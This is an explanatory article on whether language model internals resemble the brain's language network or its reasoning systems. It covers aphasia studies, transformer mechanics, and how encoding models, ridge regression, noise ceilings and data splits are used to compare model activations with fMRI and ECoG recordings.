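# Do the internals of language models resemble the brain's language network or its reasoning systems?

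## The question, the brain networks and the parts of a language model

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. They write grammatical sentences, but they also solve mathematics problems, write programs and work out what a character in a story believes. In the human brain, one network of areas handles language and responds only weakly when a person does arithmetic or thinks about somebody else's beliefs. Other networks handle those tasks. Neuroscientists and computer scientists have therefore asked which of these networks, if any, the internals of a language model resemble.

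Suppose a text runs: "Ana has seven apples and Ben has three. Ben looks at her basket and sighs. Ana likes things to be fair, so she gives him". The next word is most likely "two". Predicting it takes grammar, because "gives him" needs an object and "him" has to be Ben. It takes arithmetic, because ten apples make five each and Ben is two short. It also takes a guess about what Ben wants, because his look and his sigh are the only signs that he wants more apples. If Ana then set the apples down on a sloping table, the reader would also need some physics to predict that they roll.

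### The brain networks

The grammar and the word meanings would drive the language network. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) places this network on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes, in the left hemisphere for most people. It responds to speech, print and sign, and also when people speak or type. Sentences drive it most, lists of unconnected words less, and lists of made-up words least. A nonsense sentence such as "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" draws a stronger response than a list of made-up words, so the network responds to sentence structure as well as meaning. But a coherent passage draws no stronger response than a string of unrelated sentences.

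The sum would activate the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) used data from 449 people and found a core of 10 areas in each hemisphere. The network responds more as a task gets harder, whether the task involves mental arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code or memory for positions on a grid. The format of the problem makes little difference. The network responds to both "601 – 3 + 2 =" and "Subtract three from six hundred and one, then add two", a pair of examples from Fedorenko and colleagues. This matters for the comparison with language models, which receive their problems as text. A human also reads the problem about Ana's apples as sentences, but the sum still engages a different network from the one that parses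 them.

People use the theory of mind network to guess what Ben wants. Its main areas lie where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain, and along the midline. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) describes how stories about people's thoughts activate the right-hand junction. Pictures and films about what somebody thinks also activate the network, but descriptions of a person's looks or bodily sensations do not. The network also responds to sarcasm and hints, where a listener has to work out what the speaker intends.

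The rolling apples, which involve intuitive physics, are the least clear case. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* (2022) describes areas in the upper frontal and parietal lobes that respond more to physical prediction than to other tasks of equal difficulty. Maione and Liu (2026), in *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, examined these areas with a task in which two dots either bounce like billiard balls or chase each other like living things. One dot vanishes for three seconds, and the viewer judges whether it reappears in a possible place. Areas that respond more to bouncing than to chasing count as physics areas. In 28 adults, making a grid memory task harder raised activity in the physics areas as much as switching from chasing to bouncing did. The areas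 identified by the memory task showed no strong preference for physics. Intuitive physics therefore has areas that favour it, but they are much less distinct from the multiple demand network than the language areas are.

The default mode network, which lies largely along the brain's midline, also matters for following the story as a whole. While the language network works over a span of a few words, the default mode network connects events over minutes, in films as well as in stories. Researchers dispute its exact role, but it plausibly tracks who holds how many apples as the story goes on.

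Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language is not confined to a small, fixed set of regions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that following a conversation or a narrative is part of language and that the language network does not support it. Comparisons with models need only the narrower claim that a short test finds areas in a person's brain that respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic.

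### What fMRI and ECoG record

Most of these findings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen. Each image gives one number for each voxel, a small volume of the brain. In Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, the voxels for most participants measured 2 millimetres on a side, and the scanner took an image every two seconds. Participants read words one at a time, each shown for 450 milliseconds in one version and 200 in another, so one image spanned about four words at the slow pace and ten at the fast one. fMRI covers the whole brain, but it blurs the words of a sentence together, and each voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons.

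The same study used a localizer, a test that identifies brain areas by their stronger response to one kind of input than to a matched control. Participants read twelve-word sentences and strings of pronounceable non-words, such as one beginning "LAS TUPING CUSARISTS FICK". Within each broad region where language areas usually lie, the researchers selected the 10% of voxels whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the non-words. They did this separately for each person because the exact position of the language areas varies between brains, and averaging across brains mixes them with neighbouring areas. Three and a half minutes of scanning is enough to locate them.

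Electrocorticography, or ECoG, records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain. It follows activity over milliseconds and can separate the responses to successive words. The participants are patients, usually with epilepsy, whose surgeons place the electrodes where treatment requires, so each patient provides data from only a few areas. Within those areas, electrodes can pick up differences that fMRI blurs. Fedorenko and colleagues cite intracranial recordings in which some groups of neurons tracked single words and others tracked spans of several words, with both kinds scattered across the language network.

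### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, both explain in detail. The model receives its text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position and leaves the earlier contributions in the sum. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,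 layer ℓ performs the step

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h is the running vector at one position.

Attention heads produce the attention term, which moves information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the running vector. At the end of the apple text, where the current token is "him", a head could bring in information from "seven", "three" or "fair". Elhage and colleagues also show that a model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Such a model would have to continue the apple text from "him" alone.

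The feed-forward term comes from neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the running vector and puts it through a non-linear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by that activation:

feed-forward output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ is its fixed vector. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed effect. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running vector has entries.

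Comparisons with the brain usually refer to a model's "units", which can mean either neurons or single entries of the running vector, and the difference matters when studying a model piece by piece. A single neuron has some chance of meaning something on its own, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. A single entry of the running vector has less chance, because one could in principle rotate the whole vector space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every entry.

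After the last layer, one more matrix turns the running vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, but its parts remain the same. Nobody assigns any head or neuron to grammar or arithmetic, so if a trained model uses different heads or neurons for each, that separation formed during training.

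*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) provides terms for this separation. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world with the help of reasoning, world knowledge and social understanding, such as inferring the number two from Ana's fairness. Knowledge of what words mean is mostly formal, while general knowledge about the things they refer to is functional. Mahowald and colleagues tie formal competence in humans to whatever the language network computes, so the fit between the two is partly a matter of definition for humans, but it is an empirical question for models.

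### What "resemble" can mean

A model can resemble a brain network in at least three ways, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding kind of resemblance is shared information, which means that whatever one can read out of the brain's activity for a given sentence, one can also read out of the model's activations. Comparisons with fMRI and ECoG recordings are relevant here because they test whether a model's activations predict the brain's responses. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) takes good predictions as a sign that a model captures properties such as word predictability and sentence meaning, but warns that they don't necessarily mean the model uses the brain's algorithms.

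A model could also resemble the brain in its division of labour, with separate machinery for tasks that use separate machinery in the brain. In people, the evidence comes from brain damage and localizers. In models, researchers switch off chosen units and see which abilities get worse, or they trace the circuits behind two tasks and measure the overlap. A model with a human-like division could lose its ability to use grammar and still work out how many apples Ben needs.

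Another kind of resemblance is shared computation, in which both systems go through the same steps. One reader may add the apples, halve the total and subtract Ben's three, while another may take the difference of four and halve it. Both get two, so the answer alone doesn't show which method a reader used. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a match in outputs "weak equivalence" and reserved "strong equivalence" for systems that also share an algorithm and the basic operations it runs on. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) think a transformer trained on text is unlikely to achieve strong equivalence, and see no need for it to. Circuit analysis can recover some of a model's steps, but neither fMRI nor ECoG shows the brain's steps in comparable detail, so this kind of resemblance is currently very hard to establish.

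An experiment with small image networks shows that two systems can carry similar information but organise it very differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed half of them to sort their neurons into specialists for particular digits. Both kinds were right about 98.5% of the time. A standard similarity score, which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike, was 0.958 among ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialised ones. A measure of how the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks also did worse on heavily blurred digits. The result shows that a high similarity score of this type cannot rule out a difference in organisation, but it does not show how often models and brains differ in this way,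 because the researchers built the difference in on purpose.

Two systems can also perform the same computation with different internal patterns. *Representation biases* (2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Every step of the original computation takes place, but an observer would not find the usual patterns in the scrambled numbers. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason brains and trained networks tend to use more readable formats.

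Whether a model resembles the language network or the reasoning systems affects where to look for its goals or beliefs and how to interpret the results. In people, the language network produces and understands the sentence "Ben wants an apple", but inferring that he wants one draws on other areas. If a model resembled only the language network, an internal pattern that represented wanting might reflect only how people write about wanting. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect more than that. It found that the match with the language network follows a model's formal competence more closely than its functional competence, which keeps growing later in training. If separate parts of the model support those later abilities, a search for goals should start there. But if the same units support both grammar and reasoning, researchers would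 first have to separate the two functions. A model that resembled no brain network could still have goals, in a form that no brain uses.

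## How language and reasoning come apart in the human brain

Some of the evidence that grammar and reasoning use separate brain systems comes from patients who have lost one ability and kept the other. Damage to the language network, usually from a stroke, causes aphasia, an impairment in producing or understanding language. If arithmetic or logic depended on the brain systems that process sentences, people with the most severe aphasia should lose those abilities too.

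### Arithmetic, beliefs and logic in people with severe aphasia

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men who had lost most of their grammar to left-hemisphere damage. Given a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", the men chose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. They scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, whether they heard the sentences or read them, while guessing would give 50.

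The men could still handle order and nesting in arithmetic. Each solved at least 35 of 40 subtractions, half of which were reversed to give a negative answer, as in 13 − 59. They were also tested on 64 expressions with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. They got 45, 52 and 43 right and made only four, one and two left-to-right errors, so most of their mistakes did not come from ignoring the brackets. One man, who could not put together a clause, wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995 when asked for ever larger numbers between 2 and 3. He also had trouble writing number words but calculated well with digits, so it is unlikely that he was doing the sums in words.

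The men retained some language. All three could match many single words to pictures, and the one who wrote 2.995, a former professor with advanced training in mathematics, correctly judged whether a written sentence was grammatical in 35 of 40 cases. Varley and colleagues also say that language and arithmetic may share one mechanism for nested structure. This mechanism would have to lie outside the areas the men had lost. The damage would then have prevented them from using it for language, but not for problems written in digits.

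Reasoning about other people's beliefs can survive as well. In a false-belief test, someone moves an object while another person is away, and the participant has to work out where that person will look for it. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, gave such tests to PH, a patient with severely impaired grammar. PH had trouble even with the embedded clauses people use to report beliefs, as in "Ben thinks that Ana has seven apples", but performed almost perfectly on the tests, including a nonverbal one about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. Varley and Siegal (2000) described an earlier patient who passed false-belief tests and could also reason about causes and effects.

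*Language and thought are not the same thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016) adds music and navigation to the list of abilities that people can keep after losing nearly all language. Researchers can still explain tasks to people who cannot understand a sentence. Fedorenko told Scientific American that scientists have long practice in giving instructions without words because they also study infants and animals.

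Formal logic is the most recent addition to this evidence. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A. had also taken part in the arithmetic study two decades earlier. In one task, the men had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] by copying the last number to the front. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test that involves choosing the missing shape in a pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, respectively 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

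This evidence comes from only two patients, but one person who reasons well with hardly any grammar is enough to show that an adult can do so. Milder cases would be weaker evidence, because those patients might be reasoning with what remained of their language network. The tasks are a bigger limitation. Finding rules and completing patterns both involve guessing from examples, and neither man took a test of pure deduction, because the usual ones consist of sentences.

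### What the language network does during reasoning

Studies of patients can show that a task doesn't need the language network, but not whether healthy people use it anyway, so researchers also use brain imaging. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) measured activity in the language areas during arithmetic, music, and demanding memory and attention tasks, and found that none of them engaged those areas much. Computer code is a good test case because it has words and a grammar of its own, and in 2020 Ivanova and colleagues found that reading it relies mainly on the multiple demand network.

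Whether logical reasoning relies on the language areas took longer to settle. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) compared judging whether a conclusion follows logically with judging whether two sentences agree on who did what to whom. The Psychologist reported that the logical arguments activated prefrontal regions but not the core language areas. Kean and colleagues accept that the result suggests that logic and language are separate, but they object that the sentence task was itself demanding, so it probably engaged areas for general mental effort as well as language areas.

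Their own study avoids this problem by first locating each person's language areas with sentences and non-words, then measuring how those areas respond when a reasoning task gets harder. In the deduction task, participants judged syllogisms. An easy one has the form "If Ana is fair, she shares. Ana is fair. So she shares." A hard one has the form "If Ana is fair, she shares. She doesn't share. So she isn't fair." The sentences are about equally difficult to read, but people are slower and less accurate on the second kind. The figures below show the language network's response as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

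| Task | People | Response in the easier condition | Added by the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading non-words, then sentences | 29 | 0.74 | +1.55 (P < 0.0001) |
| Applying a known number rule, then finding an unknown one | 17 | 0.14 | +0.26 (P = 0.02) |
| Easy syllogisms, then hard ones | 23 | 1.94 | −0.04 (P = 0.71) |
| Easy shape puzzles, then hard ones | 17 | −0.22 | +0.15 (P = 0.12) |

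Finding a rule raised activity in the language network about a sixth as much as sentences did, and the total stayed below the response to non-words. Syllogisms activated the network nearly as strongly as ordinary sentences, because people have to read them, but harder deductions did not increase its activity. Replacing the real words with invented ones, as in "If the tep is ag", made no difference either. Kean and colleagues suggest that the language network works out the structure of the premises and passes it to another system, which makes the deduction.

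Different kinds of reasoning activate different brain systems. Finding rules and solving shape puzzles strongly activated the multiple demand network, but harder syllogisms did not (P > 0.48). They activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Mahowald and colleagues had assigned all logic to the multiple demand network, which now looks too simple. The brain therefore has several reasoning systems to compare with a language model.

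The imaging evidence is mixed. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, a meta-analysis that pools the locations of activity from many studies, places the inferior frontal gyrus at the core of deduction. This fold in the left frontal lobe contains part of the language network, and the meta-analysis presents its result as conflicting with accounts that treat logic as independent of language. But pooling locations across people blurs the language areas into their neighbours, and the included studies did not allow the meta-analysis to separate reading the premises from drawing the conclusion. Kean and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems, so it deserves more weight. The meta-analysis also mentions an experiment in which Coetzee and Monti temporarily suppressed activity in Broca's area, a classic language region in the same fold, and found that this impaired language processing but not thought.

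The language network does respond to at least one nonverbal task. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* examined how people combine their knowledge of objects and actions to understand an event. The network was active during the task, but the task did not depend on it.

### Language for communication or for thought

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson state their general conclusion from this work in the title of their paper, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Nature, 2024). Part of their argument is a double dissociation, meaning that either ability can fail while the other survives. Some people with aphasia lose language but can still think. Mahowald and colleagues give an example of the reverse in semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people still speak fluently but lose knowledge of the world, such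 as that pumpkins are usually orange. They fail questions about such facts even when the questions are presented as pictures.

The rest of the argument is that languages have features that suit them to communication. Grammars, for instance, tend to place related words close together, which makes their combined meaning easier to work out. Deccan Herald's *Do we need language to think* mentions a study that found this tendency in 37 languages. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson grant that language transformed human culture by letting people pass on what they know, but they hold that it reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than having created it.

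The design argument is the weaker half, because a notation that is easy for a listener to process may also be easy to think with. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, illustrates this by comparing file sizes. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, roughly as much as 30 seconds of very low-quality video. Language leaves out most of the detail in a scene and keeps what people care about, which makes inference manageable for a system with limited resources. Rothschild sees support for this in the history of AI, where the only systems with broad reasoning abilities were trained on large amounts of text. He concedes that this leaves the human case open, since people may have been able to reason first and then shaped language to fit.

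Others object to the brain evidence. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her co-authors were going too far. The neuroscientists Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough criticise the reliance on selectivity in fMRI. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that the language network might help with reasoning in bursts that are too brief for fMRI but that intracranial recordings might detect. Such bursts would change the account of how healthy people reason, but they would not explain how S.A. and G.S. were able to reason.

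Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question the separation of linguistic form from use, and the boundary is hard to draw in places. For example, inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words involves both the language network and other brain regions. Mahowald and colleagues accept that some kinds of these inferences belong on the formal side and others on the functional side.

Priming experiments test whether the structure of one item affects how people process the next, as measured in behaviour and brain responses. If it does, the two items probably share a processing step. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a study by Nakai and Okanoya (2018) that found priming between sentences and arithmetic expressions. Both can group their parts in different ways. For example, "(cute cat) sleeps" has the same shape as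 (2 × 3) + 1, and "cat (deeply sleeps)" has the same shape as 2 + (3 × 1). The result is consistent with a shared mechanism for nesting, which Varley and colleagues left open as a possibility, but it doesn't show that this mechanism is in the language network. Maruyama and colleagues (2012), also cited by Kisako and colleagues, found that nested arithmetic mainly engages areas towards the back of the brain on both sides.

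The most far-reaching objection is about learning. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, agree that grammar and sound processing become specialised with practice, but deny that this makes the rest of thought independent of language. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty with theory of mind and spatial reasoning. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. In adults, interfering with language makes it harder to learn rules, and aphasia can impair abstract comparisons, such as noticing that cherries and bricks are both red.

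Kean and colleagues challenge the evidence from adults. A stroke can damage language areas and neighbouring networks together, so language and reasoning can decline together even if they rely on separate networks. Verbal interference experiments often lack an equally difficult nonverbal task for comparison, and many use tasks such as repeating syllables, which occupy speech areas outside the language network. The evidence from children is harder to dismiss, and Kean and colleagues do not dispute it. They studied adults, and they accept that language can help people acquire logical concepts.

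The two positions are therefore more compatible than they seem. The three men in the arithmetic study had learned numbers through language long before their injuries, and could still use them after losing the words. Lupyan and colleagues themselves note that aphasia does not cause marked problems with theory of mind, and take this to mean that language helps children develop the ability. Once a person has it, other brain areas can support it without the language areas. The equivalent in a model trained on text would be reasoning machinery that developed through language but works separately from the machinery for grammar.

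### The division applied to language models

Mahowald and colleagues (preprint 2023, published 2024) applied the human distinction between language and thought to language models in order to correct two mistakes. The first is to infer from fluent text that its author can think, as people did in the 1960s with Eliza, a very simple chatbot. The second is to infer from a model's reasoning errors that it tells us nothing about language. Both inferences fail if language and thought are separate abilities. The brain's language network, for example, processes language well but can't do arithmetic.

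On the formal side, Mahowald and colleagues include several kinds of knowledge:

- which strings could be words, since "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not
- how to build new words from parts
- enough about word meanings to know which words fit which slots
- how to combine words into sentences, including oddities like "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural

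They judged that models had largely mastered this in English. GPT-2, a small model by later standards, already wrote grammatical sentences. A model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, and people scored 89%.

The functional side has four parts: formal reasoning (logic, mathematics and programming), world knowledge, social reasoning, and situation tracking (following who and what is where as a text goes on). Language models performed unevenly on these. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 failed at arithmetic with large numbers. Some models stated that a person had no dog, then immediately wrote about that person's dog. Models that seemed to pass false-belief tests scored below chance once the story mentioned that somebody had told the absent character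 where the object was. Mahowald told The New York Times in 2024 that the programs were beginning to mimic the language network but fell short on reasoning.

The second half of that no longer describes current models. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The problem is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, and had been open since the late 1970s. Versions of the proofs exist for Lean, a program that checks every step. A system that can settle such a problem does not fall short on formal reasoning. The proofs are not direct evidence about social reasoning or common sense, but mathematics was one of the clearest weaknesses on the 2023 list.

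Mahowald and colleagues also claimed, more narrowly, that training a model to predict the next word is enough for formal competence but seemingly not for functional competence. The newer results don't refute this, because developers train their strongest models further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning steps before they answer. In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues were already observing a shift from making models bigger to this kind of specialised training. How much a model could have done without the extra training is a separate question.

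Mahowald and colleagues argued that a model that uses language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Developers could build in this separation ("architectural modularity"), for example by connecting a language model to a calculator, a planner or a program that evaluates logical statements, or it could arise during training ("emergent modularity"). It can emerge in an ordinary transformer because attention heads can each specialise in different information. Some designs encourage it by dividing a layer into "experts" and sending each token to only a few of them.

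The case for modules rests largely on the brain as a working example, and on evidence that modular systems can learn from less data and handle unfamiliar problems better. Neither shows that modules are necessary, and Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that a system without them could in theory behave the same way. A model that proved VP ≠ VNP might therefore do the mathematics with parts that play no role in grammar, or with the same parts that make verbs agree with their subjects.

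Kean and colleagues ask whether the separation between language and reasoning in people follows from the demands of the tasks or is an accident of evolution. Language models have a different history, so tracing their circuits offers a way to find out. The comparison with patients is imperfect because S.A. could take in digits and shapes by sight without using his language network, whereas a text-only model receives even a bare sum through the same input layer as a sentence. Switching off the parts that read text could therefore make a model fail at arithmetic simply because it can't read the problem.

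## How model activations are compared with brain recordings

To test whether a language model's activations predict the brain's responses, researchers give the model and human participants the same text. They then fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recording at one voxel or electrode from the language model's activations. They fit only the regression to the brain data and leave the language model unchanged. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) call the regression a "mapping model" to distinguish it from the model that is supposed to resemble the brain. The method tests only whether the activations and the recordings share information.

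### From a text to a set of predictors

The amount of data varies a lot between studies. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) used fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, which gave 9,189 images per person. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ECoG recordings from epilepsy patients who listened to one 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The analysis covered 160 electrodes that responded to language.

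Researchers give the language model a transcript and save the running vector for each word after each layer. The smallest GPT-Neo model that Hong and colleagues used has 12 layers and a running vector of 768 numbers, so every word yields 12 sets of 768 activations. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researchers average the tokens' vectors. They also choose how much earlier text to include, because the vector for "him" in the story about Ana's apples depends on whether the input includes the earlier mention of Ben. Hong and colleagues gave each model as much of the podcast as would fit in its input. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used stretches of ten words.

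Researchers then have to align the activations with the recording in time. The fMRI response peaks about six seconds after the stimulus, according to *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019), and the exact delay differs between brain areas. Researchers therefore give the regression several delayed copies of the activations. In an example from *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), the scanner takes an image every two seconds, and the regression predicts the image at 30 seconds from the activations at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each activation gets a separate weight at each delay, so the regression can fit the timing of each voxel's response.

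One fMRI image also covers several words, so researchers can add up the words' activations, average them or keep only the last word's. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that this choice can affect which type of model scores best.

ECoG is fast enough for researchers to analyze each word separately. Hong and colleagues averaged the signal over a 200-millisecond window and moved the window in steps of 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before the start of a word to two seconds after it. This gave 161 window positions, and they fitted a separate regression for each combination of position, layer and electrode.

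### Ridge regression

For one voxel, the predicted response is a weighted sum of the activations:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the first activation, w₁ is its weight, and delayed copies count as further activations, so a running vector of 768 numbers at four delays needs 3,072 weights for every voxel. In one experiment from a widely used fMRI dataset by Pereira and colleagues (2018), participants read 384 sentences, and GPT-2 XL gives 1,600 activations for each sentence. With more weights than sentences, an ordinary regression can reproduce the training recordings exactly, including their noise, and then predict the recordings for new sentences poorly.

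Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

where y is the recorded response, the first sum runs over all the images or words in the training data, and the second runs over all the weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In matrix notation, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X has a row for each image or word and a column for each activation, and I is the identity matrix.

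With a single activation, the formula becomes w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with λ = 100. If Σx² were 10,000, the same penalty would shrink the weight by only about 1%. Predictions from ridge regression therefore depend mostly on patterns in which the activations vary a lot, and very little on patterns in which they vary only slightly, which may fit the training data by chance.

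Researchers choose λ by setting aside part of the training data and checking which value gives the best predictions for that part. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026), for instance, describes trying 12 values between 10 and 10,000 for each regression. This choice must not depend on the test data.

A neural network could replace the regression and might predict the recordings better, but it could also do some of the linguistic processing itself. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a flexible enough mapping could turn an early layer's features into a late layer's, erasing the difference the researchers wanted to measure. A linear map can only reweight activations and add them up, but that is enough to undo a rotation of the running vector, so a good prediction doesn't show that single units in the model match anything in the brain.

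The individual weights are hard to interpret, though Dupré la Tour and colleagues use them to see which features matter most for predicting a voxel's response. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that when predictors are correlated, the penalty partly determines how the weight is divided among them. An activation can therefore have a small weight even though it carries the relevant information. This is a serious problem for language models because their individual activations have no obvious meanings to check the weights against. It is safer to measure how well a whole layer predicts a voxel's response.

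### The brain score and the noise ceiling

The researchers then use the fitted weights to predict responses to text that was not used to fit them. They usually measure accuracy by the correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The model's brain score is the average of r over voxels or electrodes.

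Many studies report only the best-scoring layer, and Hong and colleagues also chose the best time window for each electrode. The highest of many scores is partly due to chance, so reporting only the best layer favors models with more layers. Larger models also have more activations per layer to use as predictors in the regression. To make the comparison fairer, *From Language to Cognition* takes the same number of units from every model and selects them with a localizer, much as neuroscientists select voxels.

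Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible given that noise. One way to estimate it is to repeat the text, because no model of the text could predict how a person's responses differ from one hearing to the next. Antonello and Huth's participants heard the test story five times. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead predicted each person's responses from those of all the other participants, then extrapolated to an unlimited number of participants.

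Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at r = 0.32, and the noise ceiling is r = 0.40. A paper might report this as 80% of the noise ceiling, which is a ratio of correlations (0.32 / 0.40) rather than a share of variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the predictions account for about 10% of the variance in the raw recording (0.32²). The ceiling corresponds to 16% (0.40²), so the model accounts for about 64% of the variance that any model could explain.

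Real ceilings are often lower than the one in this example. Those in *From Language to Cognition* range from 0.086, for one of the two experiments in the Pereira dataset, to 0.559, for a dataset that averages responses across the whole language network and across participants. With a ceiling of 0.086, a model could score 100% while accounting for less than 1% of the raw variance. A small error in a ceiling this low also changes the final score a lot. Some models score above 100%, and one version of a small model reached 114% on the Pereira dataset. This is possible because the ceiling is only an estimate, and because a regression fitted to one person can learn peculiarities that other people's brains don't share.

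Correlation also ignores the size of the predictions. If the recorded responses are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, r is a perfect 1, although every prediction is twice too large. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, therefore define the brain score with a different measure:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average response in the training data. A model scores 0 if it does no better than guessing that average every time, and less than 0 if it does worse. If the training average is 2, the oversized predictions score −6. The 10% in the earlier example is thus what the predictions would cover after the best possible rescaling.

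### Choosing the test text

A brain score also depends on how much the test text differs from the training text. Passages in the Pereira dataset have three or four sentences each, and participants saw each sentence for four seconds, with a four-second pause after it. A shuffled split randomly assigns sentences to training or testing, so the first and third sentences of a passage about accordions could be in the training set and the second in the test set.

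Shuffled splits let information leak from the training set to the test set. Brain signals change gradually, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the recordings for neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The model's activations for those sentences are similar too, because the sentences share a topic and the model processes the later ones with the earlier ones as context. The regression can then predict the recording for a sentence by blending what it learned from the sentences on either side, without finding any general relationship between language and the brain. Hadidi and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations that had no linguistic content and were similar only within a passage. Under shuffled splits, these predicted the recordings about as well as a real language model's activations did.

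A contiguous split holds out whole passages, stories or stretches of a recording, so that neighbouring material stays together. The artificial activations score zero on such a test because nothing learned from them on the training passages applies to a new one. Researchers should split the data the same way when choosing λ.

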